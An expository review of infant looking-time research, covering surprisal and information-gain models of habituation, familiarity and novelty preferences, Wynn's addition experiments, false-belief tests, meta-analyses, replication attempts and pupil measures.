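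In their first experiment, 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months watched a box open and close repeatedly. A toy was always inside the first time. After that, it appeared with a probability that the researchers varied from trial to trial, between never and always. The sequence continued until the infant looked away for a full second. Kidd and colleagues then calculated what an ideal learner, with a perfect memory of the sequence, would have expected at each point:

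p = (n + 1) / (N + K)

Here n is the number of times an event has occurred so far, N is the total number of events, and K is the number of kinds of event. The added 1 keeps an event that has not yet happened from having a probability of zero. After ten openings that all revealed the toy, the learner gives another appearance a probability of 11/12 (0.13 bits of surprisal) and an empty box a probability of 1/12 (3.6 bits).

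The infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a probability of roughly 0.42. They were more likely to look away when an event was either more predictable or more surprising than this. A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop up from three boxes, produced the same U-shaped curve.

In the first experiment, an event one standard deviation from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by only about 5%, and the effect barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In the second experiment, the increase was 43% when the calculation took account of which toy had appeared just before. Infants seldom look away early, before any event can become very predictable or very surprising, and this could by itself produce the curve. The curve remained after Kidd and colleagues allowed for this.

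A U-shaped average could also conceal two kinds of infant, some who leave when events are predictable and others who leave when events are surprising. Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin, in *Rich analysis and rational models*, therefore fitted a separate curve to each infant:

P(look away) = exp(β₀ + β₂(x − β₁) + β₃(x − β₁)²)

In this formula, x is the surprisal of the current event, β₀ sets the infant's overall tendency to look away, β₁ shifts the curve sideways, and β₂ tilts it. A positive β₃ bends the curve into a U. The fitted curves were also U-shaped for individual infants, so the shape was not an artifact of averaging.

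The same analysis also modeled forgetting, and the best fit implied that infants forget quickly. Suppose toy A appears once and then toy B appears once. A learner with perfect memory would give A and B a 40% chance each of appearing next, and toy C, which has not appeared, a 20% chance. With roughly the fitted values, the chances are 30% for A, 43% for B and 27% for C. An event's surprisal for an infant can therefore differ from its surprisal for an ideal learner who saw the same sequence.

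If Kidd and colleagues are right, longer looking means more surprise only up to the low point of the U-shaped curve. Beyond it, infants should look away sooner from the more surprising of two events. Researchers who use violation-of-expectation tests usually assume that longer looking means more surprise, and infants do look longer at many events that adults consider impossible, as they did at the box in midair. This fits the curve if infants find such events only moderately surprising, or if a different process takes over when they see something inexplicable. Kidd and colleagues do not claim that surprisal is the only influence on attention.

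However, nobody can calculate how many bits of surprisal a floating box has for a 4-month-old, and without that number the U-shaped curve is nearly as flexible as the Hunter and Ames model. In *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, Raz, Cao and colleagues (2025) worked out the curve's predictions for an ordinary habituation experiment. Infants should come to prefer novelty if the stimulus starts below the most attractive level of surprisal, come to prefer the familiar if it starts above that level, and have no preference if it starts at that level.

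### Looking as a series of decisions

The surprisal curve describes when infants leave a stream of separate events, but it does not explain why an infant would look at a single picture for ten seconds instead of taking it in at a glance. *Habituation Reflects Optimal Exploration Over Noisy Perceptual Samples* (Cao, Raz and colleagues, 2023) proposes that one glance is not enough because perception is noisy. Its model, RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation), simulates a learner who keeps looking as long as another glance is likely to be informative.

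The 2023 version used descriptions of the stimuli that the researchers wrote by hand. In the 2025 version, an image-recognition network converts each picture into a position in a space where similar pictures lie close together. Each moment of looking gives the learner a sample of this position with random error added.

The learner tries to form a concept of what it is shown, described by a center μ and a spread σ. If it sees one cartoon animal repeatedly, μ is roughly where that animal lies in the space, and σ is how much the examples vary. After each sample z, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about μ and σ, giving more weight to values that make the sample more probable.

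Before taking another sample, the learner estimates how much that sample would change its beliefs. This quantity is the expected information gain:

EIG = E[ KL( P(μ, σ | z₍t+1₎) ‖ P(μ, σ | z₍t₎) ) ]

P(μ, σ | z₍t₎) represents the learner's beliefs after the current sample, and P(μ, σ | z₍t+1₎) represents its beliefs after the next one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new beliefs differ from the old. Since the learner hasn't yet seen the next sample, E averages this divergence over the possible samples, weighted by their probability.

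The learner then compares this gain with a constant, EIG_env, which represents what it could learn by looking elsewhere. The probability that it continues is

P(keep looking) = exp(EIG) / (exp(EIG) + exp(EIG_env))

so it usually leaves sooner when there is less to learn, but not always at the same moment. The number of samples it takes before leaving represents looking time.

A simplified case shows why looking declines. Suppose the learner only has to estimate one number, and the learner's initial uncertainty and the error in each sample both have a variance of 1. After n samples, the expected gain from the next one is ½ log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)). This is 0.5 bits for the first sample, 0.29 for the second, 0.13 for the fifth and 0.07 for the tenth. If the expected gain from looking elsewhere in the room were 0.1 bits, a learner that always chose the larger gain would look away after six samples.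 In the full model, looking recovers when a new animal appears, because there is more to learn about it than about the familiar one. The learner therefore never has a reason to prefer the familiar animal.

### Testing the model on infants

This last prediction contradicts Hunter and Ames. Raz and colleagues tested it with 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months, observing them at home over video calls. Each infant saw six blocks of animations. In each block, a cartoon animal first appeared between zero and nine times, for five seconds each time, including the time a curtain took to open and close. Then the infant saw either the same animal again or a different one, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked before turning away for two seconds.

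Each infant went through three exposure levels twice, once with the familiar animal at the end and once with a new one. One group had 0, 4 and 8 exposures, another 1, 3 and 9, and a third 2, 4 and 6. Most earlier studies compared different infants at different exposure levels, which makes it harder to separate the effect of exposure from differences between infants.

Infants spent steadily less time looking at the familiar animal as they saw it more often. After eight or nine exposures, they looked reliably longer at a new animal. They did not look longer at the familiar one at any level of exposure, and 470 adults who watched similar sequences at their own pace showed no familiarity preference either. Raz and colleagues also tested 64 children aged 3 to 5 in their 2023 paper, which reported on the first 66 of the infants. The children looked longer at a new creature after seeing the old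 one only once.

These results do not rule out familiarity preferences. Only about 35 infants contributed data at most exposure levels, so the experiment could have missed a small preference. The animals may also have been so easy to take in that even one exposure carried the infants past t*. A defender of Hunter and Ames can always make this reply, since the model has no threshold for what counts as brief exposure. But the experiment should have detected familiarity preferences as large as those some older studies reported. The results also call for caution because infants who saw an earlier set of creatures had shown no replicable habituation or preference of any kind, and the researchers switched to more appealing animals before running these tests.

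Raz and colleagues also compared different rules for when the simulated learner should stop looking. A rule based on expected information gain fitted the looking times about as well as one based on how much the last sample had changed the learner's beliefs. A rule based on surprisal did worse for both infants and adults, mainly because it mispredicted how long they would look at familiar animals. Under this rule, higher surprisal always made the learner more likely to keep looking, so its poor fit is evidence against the common assumption that looking simply increases with surprise. The researchers did not fit a U-shaped curve to their data, so this result doesn't count against that account.

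Because RANCH predicts how long infants will look, researchers can also learn from its errors. In a second experiment, 123 infants saw an animal eight or nine times and then a change. With the settings that had worked best in the first experiment, the model accounted for about two thirds of the variation in infants' looking. It correctly predicted a large response when a vegetable replaced the animal and a small one when the animal faced the other way. But infants responded more strongly than it predicted when one animal became two, a discrepancy that a theory predicting only "longer" or "shorter" looking would not have revealed. Raz and colleagues suggest that infants were responding to number itself, which the model cannot represent.

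### Familiarity preferences from the same principles

RANCH does not settle what a rational infant would do. Karni, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, also start from a learner who seeks information, but derive the shift from familiarity to novelty that RANCH excludes. They propose that the value of looking at a stimulus is

value = gain × need

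Gain is how much the infant would learn by looking, and it falls with exposure as it does in RANCH. Need is how often the infant expects to encounter the stimulus again. It rises with exposure, because something that has appeared often will probably appear again.

Suppose that over four exposures gain falls from 8 to 6, 3 and 1, while need rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 3. The value of looking, which is gain times need, is then 8, 12, 9 and 3. If a new stimulus always has a value of 8, the infant will come to prefer the familiar stimulus and later the new one, as Hunter and Ames proposed. These numbers are invented, and Karni and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. But the paper shows that two reasonable assumptions about why infants want information lead to opposite predictions about early preferences.

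Whether infants prefer familiar or novel stimuli may also depend on what they are trying to learn. Raz and colleagues cite reviews of many experiments in which infants picked out words from speech. In their native language, infants preferred familiar words throughout the first year. When they had to learn new words from statistical patterns in the sounds, they preferred novelty from 4 to 11 months. Exposure and age alone do not easily explain this difference.

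ManyBabies 5, an international collaboration, aims to test the Hunter and Ames model on at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old, with about 40 laboratories testing roughly 32 each. On each of 12 trials, an infant becomes familiar with a picture and then sees it together with a new one. The pictures are geometric patterns or invented creatures, in simple and complex versions. A simple creature has one appendage and a complex one has four. Where possible, the laboratories wait until each infant has looked for a set total time, so that easily distracted infants get the same exposure as the others.

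In 2023, *ManyBabies 5* planned to finish collecting data in June 2024 and submit the results by the end of that year. The work has taken longer, and Lancaster University's project page gives an end date of August 2026. As of early December 2026, the collaboration does not appear to have published its results.

The collaboration hypothesizes that infants will prefer novelty more strongly after longer exposure, at older ages and for simpler pictures. Both RANCH and Hunter and Ames predict the effect of longer exposure, so confirming it would not decide between them. It will be more informative to see whether infants with little exposure prefer the familiar picture.

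### What the direction and size of a difference can show

These accounts differ over how looking time depends on an infant's internal state. Suppose that infants look for 6 seconds at an event with 0.1 bits of surprisal, 12 seconds at one with 1.25 bits, and 5 seconds at one with 4 bits. A psychologist who assumed that surprise always lengthens looking would conclude that the 4-bit event was the least surprising, when it was the most. Differences in looking time would also be a poor guide to differences in surprisal, since looking times differ by only 1 second between the events at 0.1 and 4 bits but by 6 seconds between those at 0.1 and 1.25 bits.

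A psychologist who doesn't know how looking time depends on surprise can still use a reliable difference in looking between matched events, in either direction, as evidence that infants discriminate between them. To conclude that infants found one event more surprising, the psychologist must also know whether looking rises or falls with surprise over the relevant range. Concluding that one expectation is twice as strong as another requires knowing the shape of the whole function. The same limits apply to inferring what a language model believes from its surprisal, which can change merely because a phrase is repeated.

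Control groups can rule out other causes of a difference in looking time, but they can't establish the function that relates looking time to surprisal. A psychologist has to specify that function before seeing the results, or estimate it from events whose surprisal is already known, as Kidd and colleagues did with their boxes. But a function estimated from toys in boxes may not hold for an object that seems to pass through a solid screen.

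## Low-level explanations of infant looking, and how they were tested

The critics of the drawbridge experiment offered a low-level explanation, one that attributes a difference in looking to surface features of what infants saw rather than to any belief about it. By the late 1990s, psychologists had proposed similar explanations for many of the best-known infant findings. Researchers disagreed about which side had to prove its case.

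### Who has to prove what

Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke debated the question in April 1997 at a meeting of the Society for Research in Child Development. Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, asked how much of the cognition was in the infant and how much in the theorist's mind, and called the prevailing interpretations "much too rich". He wanted researchers to rule out every possible perceptual explanation of a looking difference before crediting infants with knowledge.

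Such a rule would guard against confounds like the position of the midair box. But Spelke (1998) replied in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* that no experiment could meet Haith's standard, because every scientific finding has infinitely many alternative explanations.

In an experiment by Karen Wynn, infants saw one doll on a stage and then a second doll go behind the screen that hid the first, and they seemed to expect two dolls. Haith suggested that each doll might have left a lingering sensory trace. Spelke answered that such traces in adults last less than a tenth as long as this would require, and that nobody had found longer ones in infants. Traces also could not explain experiments in which objects stayed hidden for much longer, or in which infants never saw the hidden surfaces. Spelke proposed that both sides should have to give evidence for the processes they invoke,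 and that any account should cover all the relevant findings.

Spelke's standard is fairer than Haith's, but a weaker version of Haith's rule still applies. Researchers should at least rule out low-level influences, such as familiarity, that other experiments have shown to affect looking in similar conditions.

### Adding and subtracting dolls

Wynn's 1992 experiment became a test case for such explanations. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen and came out empty. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Other infants started with two dolls and saw the hand take one away, and they looked longer if there were still two dolls than if there was one. In a further experiment, infants who had seen one doll added to another looked longer at three dolls than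 at two. Wynn concluded that infants can calculate the results of simple addition and subtraction and that this ability is innate, although 5-month-olds may have learned it since birth.

Cohen and Marks (2002), in *How infants process addition and subtraction events*, suggested that two simpler tendencies could produce all three results. Infants might look longer at the number of dolls they had seen before the screen went up, and longer when there was more to look at.

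| Event | Outcomes compared | Infants looked longer at | Familiarity favors | More items favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 | neither | 3 |
| 2 − 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two tendencies conflict in the first row, so familiarity has to be the stronger of them.

Cohen and Marks repeated the addition and subtraction events but showed each infant outcomes of zero, one, two and three objects. The infants looked longest at the number of objects they had seen at the start. In another experiment nobody added or removed anything, and infants again looked longest at the starting number, even though it was the only possible outcome. Infants who saw only the outcomes tended to look longer at larger numbers.

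In a reply published alongside a commentary by Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, Wynn objected that three quarters of these outcomes were impossible, compared with half in the original study, so the infants might have learned to expect anything. The timing also didn't match, since infants who saw only the outcomes did not start to prefer larger numbers until the second half of the trials, whereas Wynn's infants had preferred three dolls to two from the beginning. Wynn argued that finding a tendency in one experiment does not show that it caused the results of another.

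Carey proposed testing this directly by running the standard experiment with and without the addition or subtraction, keeping everything else the same. If familiarity explains the result, infants should prefer the starting number in both versions. Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2010) ran much the same comparison in *The role of perceptual and cognitive processes in addition–subtraction studies*. When toys were added or subtracted, 32 infants looked for 10.9 seconds at the impossible number of toys and 7.8 seconds at the possible one. Another 32 infants saw the toys for equally long, but the hand went behind the screen empty and came out empty. They looked longer at the new number (9.6 seconds) than at the familiar one (7.7 seconds).

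The familiarity explanation predicts the opposite of this second result. However, the new number was also impossible, since an empty hand should have changed nothing, so the result cannot show whether these infants responded to novelty or to impossibility. An infant who kept track of the toys would behave as both groups did. Familiarity can still matter in this procedure. Slater and colleagues cite an experiment by Clearfield and Westfahl in which infants who first saw a single doll on eight trials then looked longer at the correct outcome of 1 + 1.

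Infants could also notice a wrong number of toys without doing arithmetic. They could keep a separate mental record of each toy, which psychologists call an object file, and notice when one of the records is wrong, without representing the number two. Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, used an eye tracker to find out which toy infants looked at. When two toys remained after a subtraction, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at the one the hand had taken away. After an addition, when both toys should have been there, only 10 of 17 looked longer at the toy in the same position. Infants who liked the familiar pair should have looked at both toys equally. Infants who had calculated that 2 − 1 = 1 should have paid more attention to both, because the total was wrong. The result fits object files best, but it is weaker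 evidence against arithmetic than against familiarity, because Bremner and colleagues concede that even an infant who calculated might look mostly at the extra toy.

Wynn's basic finding seems to be real. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 12 studies, with 550 infants in total, and found that infants reliably looked longer at the incorrect number, though they thought some publication bias was likely. Carey also describes studies in which infants of about 7 or 8 months responded to the wrong number of solid objects but not to the wrong number of sand piles, which looked identical to the objects when at rest. Familiarity was the same for both materials, so it cannot explain the difference.

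### The toy in the green box

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used looking time to study a more demanding ability, understanding that another person can believe something false. Their 15-month-olds watched a person put a toy in a green box and then, on two more trials, reach toward that box. Different groups then saw different events, after which the person reached toward either the green box or a yellow one.

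| What infants saw before the test | Where the person should think the toy is | Reach that drew longer looking |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moved while the person watched | Green | Yellow |
| The toy moved to yellow while the person was away | Green | Yellow |
| The toy moved to yellow while the person watched | Yellow | Green |
| The toy moved to yellow while the person watched, then back to green while the person was away | Yellow | Green |

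In all four groups, infants looked longer when the person reached toward the box where the person should not have expected the toy. In the second and fourth groups, the expected reach was toward the wrong box, so infants who relied only on the toy's actual location would have shown the opposite preference.

Heyes (2014) argued in *False belief in infancy* that perceptual novelty could explain this pattern. Infants might see the events as moving colors and shapes, and look longer at whichever movement was newer. The first group had seen three movements toward green and none toward yellow, so a reach toward yellow was new to them. Infants in the third group had just seen the toy move toward yellow, which made a reach toward yellow less new.

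The second group had seen the toy move toward yellow as well, so Heyes also had to assume that the person's sudden return distracted these infants and disrupted their memory of what they had just seen. Psychologists call this retroactive interference and have found it in pigeons, monkeys and human infants. According to the supporting notes to *False Belief in Infancy*, the interruption erased the fourth group's memory of the toy's return to green but left their memory of its earlier movement to yellow intact.

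Heyes agreed that infants look longer at what they do not expect, but argued that the expectation is about a pattern of movement rather than a person's belief. Heyes also objected to inventing a new explanation for each experiment, and applied this one to more than 20 of them.

But the explanation does not easily account for the third group. These infants had already seen three movements toward green, so seeing one toy move toward yellow should not make a reach toward green newer than a reach toward yellow. The explanation works only if infants quickly forgot the earlier trials. Scott and Baillargeon (2014), in *How fresh a look?*, said they knew of no evidence that infants forget repeated events so fast, or that a person's return generally disrupts infants' memory.

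They also described a more direct test. In an earlier study, 18-month-olds saw two toy penguins that looked the same when whole, but one came apart into two pieces. A woman repeatedly hid a key inside the two-piece penguin and put it back together. While she was away, an experimenter assembled the two-piece penguin, placed it under a transparent cover, and hid the other penguin under an opaque one. When the woman returned with her key, infants looked longer if she reached for the penguin she could see, as if they expected her to mistake it for the one-piece penguin and look for the other under the opaque cover.

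According to Heyes, the woman's return made infants forget which penguin was visible, and a reach toward a whole penguin was new to them. If so, infants should respond the same way when she has no key. But when Scott and Baillargeon repeated the events with an empty-handed woman, infants looked about equally at the two reaches. Heyes replied that infants without the key to watch might not have told the penguins apart during the earlier trials. This is possible, but it adds another assumption, and infants who track colors and shapes should notice that one penguin is in two pieces.

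Even if the low-level explanation fails, infants may not be representing what a particular person believes. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the person in the false-belief test with someone who had not seen the earlier events. The 16-month-olds expected the newcomer to act on the first person's belief, whether it was true or false. Adults know that beliefs belong to individuals, so the infants' expectation did not quite match what an adult means by "she thinks the toy is in the green box". Related results based on where toddlers look in anticipation have also been hard to replicate.

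### Two kinds of novelty in 76 studies

Arguments about single experiments cannot show whether perceptual novelty explains the VoE effect in general. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, therefore combined 76 studies of how infants understand objects and people's actions, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They calculated two scores from the same infants:

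VoE = looking at the first unexpected event − looking at the first expected event

PN = looking at the first expected event − looking at the last familiar event

PN stands for perceptual novelty. In every study, the expected event looked new, for example because a ball rolled along a new path, but it did not violate any expectation. An infant who looked for 6 seconds at the last familiar event, 8 at the expected one and 10 at the unexpected one would score 2 seconds on both measures.

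The average VoE effect was 2.1 seconds and the average perceptual-novelty effect was 1.7 seconds. In standardized units, which divide a difference by the usual spread of the measurements, the effects were 0.290 and 0.239. Both were reliably above zero but did not differ reliably from each other. Infants looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies.

Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. One suggested that small studies with weak VoE effects were missing, while another found no shortage of nonsignificant results. Two methods of correcting for missing studies reduced the estimated VoE effect to 0.166 and 0.228, both still reliably above zero.

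A simple preference for visual novelty cannot explain these results, because Kunin and colleagues included only studies in which the expected event looked at least as new as the unexpected one. With that preference alone, infants should have looked equally long at both events, or longer at the expected one.

They then looked for predictors of each effect. Age predicted only the VoE effect, which was smaller in studies of older infants. Habituation predicted only the perceptual-novelty effect, which was 0.338 larger in studies that habituated infants than in those that showed every infant a fixed number of trials. The VoE effect hardly differed between these two kinds of study.

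The same pattern appeared among individual infants. In the studies with a fixed number of trials, infants whose looking had fallen by half had a larger perceptual-novelty effect than the others, but an almost identical VoE effect. Kunin and colleagues consider the results on individual habituation their strongest evidence that infants respond separately to what is visually new and to what is unexpected.

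### What different predictors can show

If a single process caused both effects, a factor that strengthened one should usually strengthen the other. Finding a different predictor for each effect is therefore evidence against a single cause.

However, part of the habituation result may come from how the scores are calculated. A habituation phase ends when an infant's looks have become short, and the perceptual-novelty score subtracts the last of those looks. If an infant's looks varied at random between 4 and 12 seconds, the phase would tend to end after a run of short looks, and the next look would probably be longer even if nothing on the stage had changed. This would raise the perceptual-novelty score but not the VoE score, which leaves out the last familiar trial. The smaller effect in older infants also need not mean that the response itself weakens with age, because, as Kunin and colleagues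 acknowledge, researchers may give older infants subtler tests.

The finding that habituation made no difference to the VoE effect is more informative. If the familiarity preference that critics saw in the drawbridge experiment were common, infants who had not habituated should show larger VoE effects, at least when the unexpected event repeats a familiar motion. Kunin and colleagues found no sign of this, and the VoE effect was no larger in studies where the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one. But their sample did not include the drawbridge experiments, and it left out several papers that reported familiarity preferences, because they lacked the necessary figures.

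Even if expectation and visual novelty affect looking separately, it would still be unclear what infants expect. Infants in Wynn's experiment could simply expect the doll the hand took away to be gone, which would produce a VoE effect without any arithmetic. Testing whether the expectation is about number requires events for which the possible expectations predict different outcomes, as Bremner and colleagues had when they examined which toy infants looked at. Averaging over more studies cannot replace such a test if every study confounds the same two expectations. A large VoE effect also does not rule out other low-level cues, such as a display that infants find attractive from the start. Similar cues can affect tests of video models.

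### When the simpler explanation is better

Psychologists often prefer whichever explanation credits infants with less ability, but it is not always clear which one does. Cohen and Marks ended their paper with similar advice, and Kelly Mix endorsed it in a commentary published beside Carey's. Carey pointed out that an infant who finds a scene familiar must have stored some representation of an earlier scene and compared the two. Cohen and Marks had not specified what that representation contained. If it recorded how many objects were on the stage, the familiarity explanation would still require part of the ability it was supposed to make unnecessary.

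Spelke argued that a theory of development should be simple as a whole. A theory in which young infants have no knowledge has a simple starting point, but it may need a more complicated account of how they acquire what adults know.

Separate low-level explanations for each experiment can also be less simple, taken together, than a single expectation that predicts every result, and much harder to refute. Cohen and Marks's explanation depends on infants looking longer at what is familiar, while Heyes's depends on them looking longer at what is new. Both could be right, since the infants differed in age and in how much they had seen. But if critics can choose the direction after seeing each result, they can explain all 1,024 patterns that ten experiments with two possible outcomes each could produce, while an account that fixes the direction in advance allows only one.

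Heyes's explanation applies the same few processes throughout, which makes it better than a patchwork of separate explanations and also means that the penguin experiment could count against it. A low-level explanation is preferable when its processes operate under the conditions of the original experiment and it predicts the results at least as well as the higher-level explanation. The familiarity explanation of Wynn's finding met neither requirement in the experiments by Slater and colleagues.

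Defenders of richer interpretations can be just as flexible. Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, complain that researchers in this tradition treat a positive result as proof of an ability and blame a negative one on memory, motivation or task difficulty. Wynn's suggestion that four different outcomes had overloaded the infants is open to this complaint until someone tests it. Wynn proposed testing it by dividing the outcomes among groups, so that each infant sees only one possible and one impossible number.

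## Replication, other bodily measures and the case for keeping the method

Arguing about what caused a difference in looking is worthwhile only if the difference appears again when the experiment is repeated. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives similar results under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures. For example, a tape measure reliably measures children's height. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they are older, but height is not a valid measure of reading ability.

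Psychologists may mean different things when they say that a finding "did not replicate". The measure may be so noisy that a real effect appears in some samples and not in others. The effect may not exist. Or the task may not have led the infants to use the ability being tested, in which case the result provides no evidence about whether they have it.

### Looking ahead

VoE tests record how infants react to an event, while tests of anticipatory looking record where they look before it happens. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra used anticipatory looking to test whether 2-year-olds understand false beliefs. A puppet put a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watched from behind a panel with a window above each box. The windows lit up, a sound played, and she reached through the window above the ball. After two of these warm-up trials, the puppet took the ball away while the woman was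 turned around. Most of the 20 toddlers in the analysis then looked to the window above the box where she should have expected the ball to be.

Two of the original authors later helped repeat the experiment with 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, report that only 22 of the 49 toddlers in the main analysis looked first to the correct side, about the number expected by chance.

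Both studies analyzed only toddlers who had looked to the correct side in the second warm-up trial, when the woman knew where the ball was. This rule was meant to select toddlers who were predicting her actions, but in the replication only 49 of 90 attentive toddlers (54%) passed. If toddlers who were not predicting looked left or right at random, only about 8 of the 90 were predicting, and about 41 of the 49 passed by luck. The original study may have had the same problem. In that study, 20 of 31 toddlers passed, and random looking would produce at least that many passes about 7% of the time.

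Kampis and colleagues therefore say their result can't be interpreted as evidence about whether toddlers understand beliefs, because the task did not get the toddlers to predict even an ordinary reach. Adults can fail this kind of test too. In one version by Wang and Leslie, the object stayed in its new box, and adults did not look to the correct place, although they could surely work out where the person would search.

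Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) had already encountered this difficulty in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*. Of 48 children aged 2 to 3, 27 failed the warm-up, and only 7 of the 20 who remained in the analysis looked first to the correct door. Boredom probably doesn't explain the warm-up failures, because the children who failed had watched the screen about as much as those who passed. A second experiment also failed with 78 toddlers but succeeded with 115 adults, though many of the adults also failed the warm-up.

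A failure is more informative when children do make predictions. In *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) followed 185 children, not all of whom took part at every age. The children watched cartoons in which an animal followed a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each end. In the false-belief trials, the mouse switched boxes, sometimes while the animal was watching and sometimes not, and then left without the animal seeing. The table gives the children's average scores for looking to the correct box, where guessing would give 50%.

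| Age | Animal knew where the mouse was | Animal saw the switch | Animal missed the switch | False-belief trials combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

An animal that saw the switch should search the second box, and one that missed it should search the first. Children who ignored the animal's belief and looked wherever the mouse had last been would score above 50% when the animal saw the switch and below 50% when it didn't, which is the pattern in the table. The trials in which the animal missed the switch demanded more memory, but forgetting alone would only lower scores to 50%. The children were evidently predicting the animal's goal, so the result is evidence that they did not use its belief in this task.

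### Choosing the helper

The best candidate for an effect that is absent, or much smaller than first reported, comes from a test of which character infants reach for, not how long they look. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who had helped another climb a hill to one who had hindered it. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test in 37 laboratories, in which Hamlin took part. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34%. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one who had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

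If about half of the 567 infants saw the helper, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the result rules out a strong preference but not a weak one. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, does not exist, or develops later. Infants might also tell helpers from hinderers without reaching for the one they prefer. The result therefore casts doubt on a finding about social preferences, but it is not a failed test of the VoE method.

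### One experiment in three settings

At least one VoE result has held up well. Infants watch an animated character jump over a barrier several times. The barrier then becomes lower, and the character makes either a suitably low jump or a needlessly high one. Infants look longer at the high jump, as if they expected the character to move efficiently.

*An Asynchronous, Hands-Off Workflow for Looking Time Experiments With Infants* (Raz, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) compared this experiment in a laboratory, over Zoom and in an automated version that families ran at home. In the automated version, parents ended a trial when their infant looked away, and software used the webcam video to estimate where the infant was looking. An infant who looked at the efficient jump for 20 seconds would be expected to look at the inefficient one for about 27 seconds in the laboratory, 26.5 over Zoom and 25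 in the automated version.

The averages are similar, but the Zoom and automated data are much noisier than the laboratory data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 20 infants in the laboratory, 80 over Zoom or 90 in the automated version. By a rough calculation, a Zoom study of 20 infants would detect it only about a third of the time. VoE studies have typically used 16 to 24 infants, but Kunin and colleagues estimated from their meta-analysis that most would need 80 to 100. Small studies of a real effect will therefore often contradict each other, even if all of them are done properly.

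Raz and colleagues ran three other classic VoE experiments over Zoom. Infants looked longer when a person changed goals and when an object floated in midair. In the third experiment, 32 infants did not look longer when a fan seemed to rotate through a solid object, which violates the same principle as in the drawbridge experiment. Infants do respond to such violations in some laboratory studies, so they may have weaker expectations about solid objects shown on a flat screen.

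The jumping result is reliable, but repeating it does not show that it measures what infants expect. The character had first jumped over a taller barrier, so the needlessly high jump was also the more familiar movement. An infant who preferred familiar movements would look longer at the high jump in all three settings. A repeat with the same animations has the same confound, so only a change in the design could rule out this explanation.

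### Pupils and brain activity

Pupils widen within seconds when people are surprised, so researchers hoped to measure pupils instead of running long looking trials. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, showed infants aged 9 to 10 months short sequences of pictures that ended in an expected or unexpected way. The sequences concerned number, solidity, people's actions and whether objects hold together. Only 21 of the 65 infants gave enough usable data, and their pupils responded no differently to unexpected endings than to expected ones.

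A different analysis might have given a different answer, so the researchers tried 3,058 combinations of reasonable choices, such as which trials to exclude and which seconds to average. In 93.3% of them, the difference was not statistically significant. In 200, pupils were significantly wider for unexpected endings, and in 5 they were significantly wider for expected ones. The researchers then shuffled the labels "expected" and "unexpected" at random 500 times, which removes any real effect, and reran all the analyses each time. An average of about 151 analyses were significant per shuffle, compared with 205 for the real data, so the effect, if there is one, is very small.

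Yet the same pictures had produced a clear response in the electrical brain activity of a partly overlapping group of infants. The infants' brains apparently distinguished the endings, so lack of knowledge is not the most likely reason for the pupil result. Pupils may respond weakly to this kind of surprise before the first birthday, or 21 infants may have been too few to detect the response.

Brightness also changes pupil size, so the pictures need to be carefully matched for brightness. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals...*, solved this problem by making the outcomes identical. For example, a screen opened to show an empty place, which was surprising only if the infant had seen an object there. The pupils of 18-month-olds responded to the disappearance, but those of 10-month-olds did not. Pätzold and Liszkowski attribute this difference to what the younger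 infants represent, but looking-time experiments suggest that even 4-month-olds keep track of hidden objects. Pupil size may therefore not reflect this kind of surprise at 10 months.

### Whether to abandon the method

Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that psychologists should stop using VoE tests. Paulus gives two reasons to doubt the inference from looking to knowledge. People also stare from fear, desire or disgust, so a long look may not indicate surprise. Even when it does, the surprise may not indicate the particular knowledge that the psychologist has in mind.

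Paulus also objects that nothing in infants' daily lives confirms the results. Psychologists devised intelligence tests after seeing people behave intelligently. But researchers have concluded from VoE studies that infants understand social dominance, even though nobody sees infants form stable groups with leaders and followers. Older children also sometimes fail other tests of the abilities that researchers attribute to infants from VoE studies. Defenders can reply that these other tests demand too much, but Paulus asks how anyone could then show that the VoE result was wrong.

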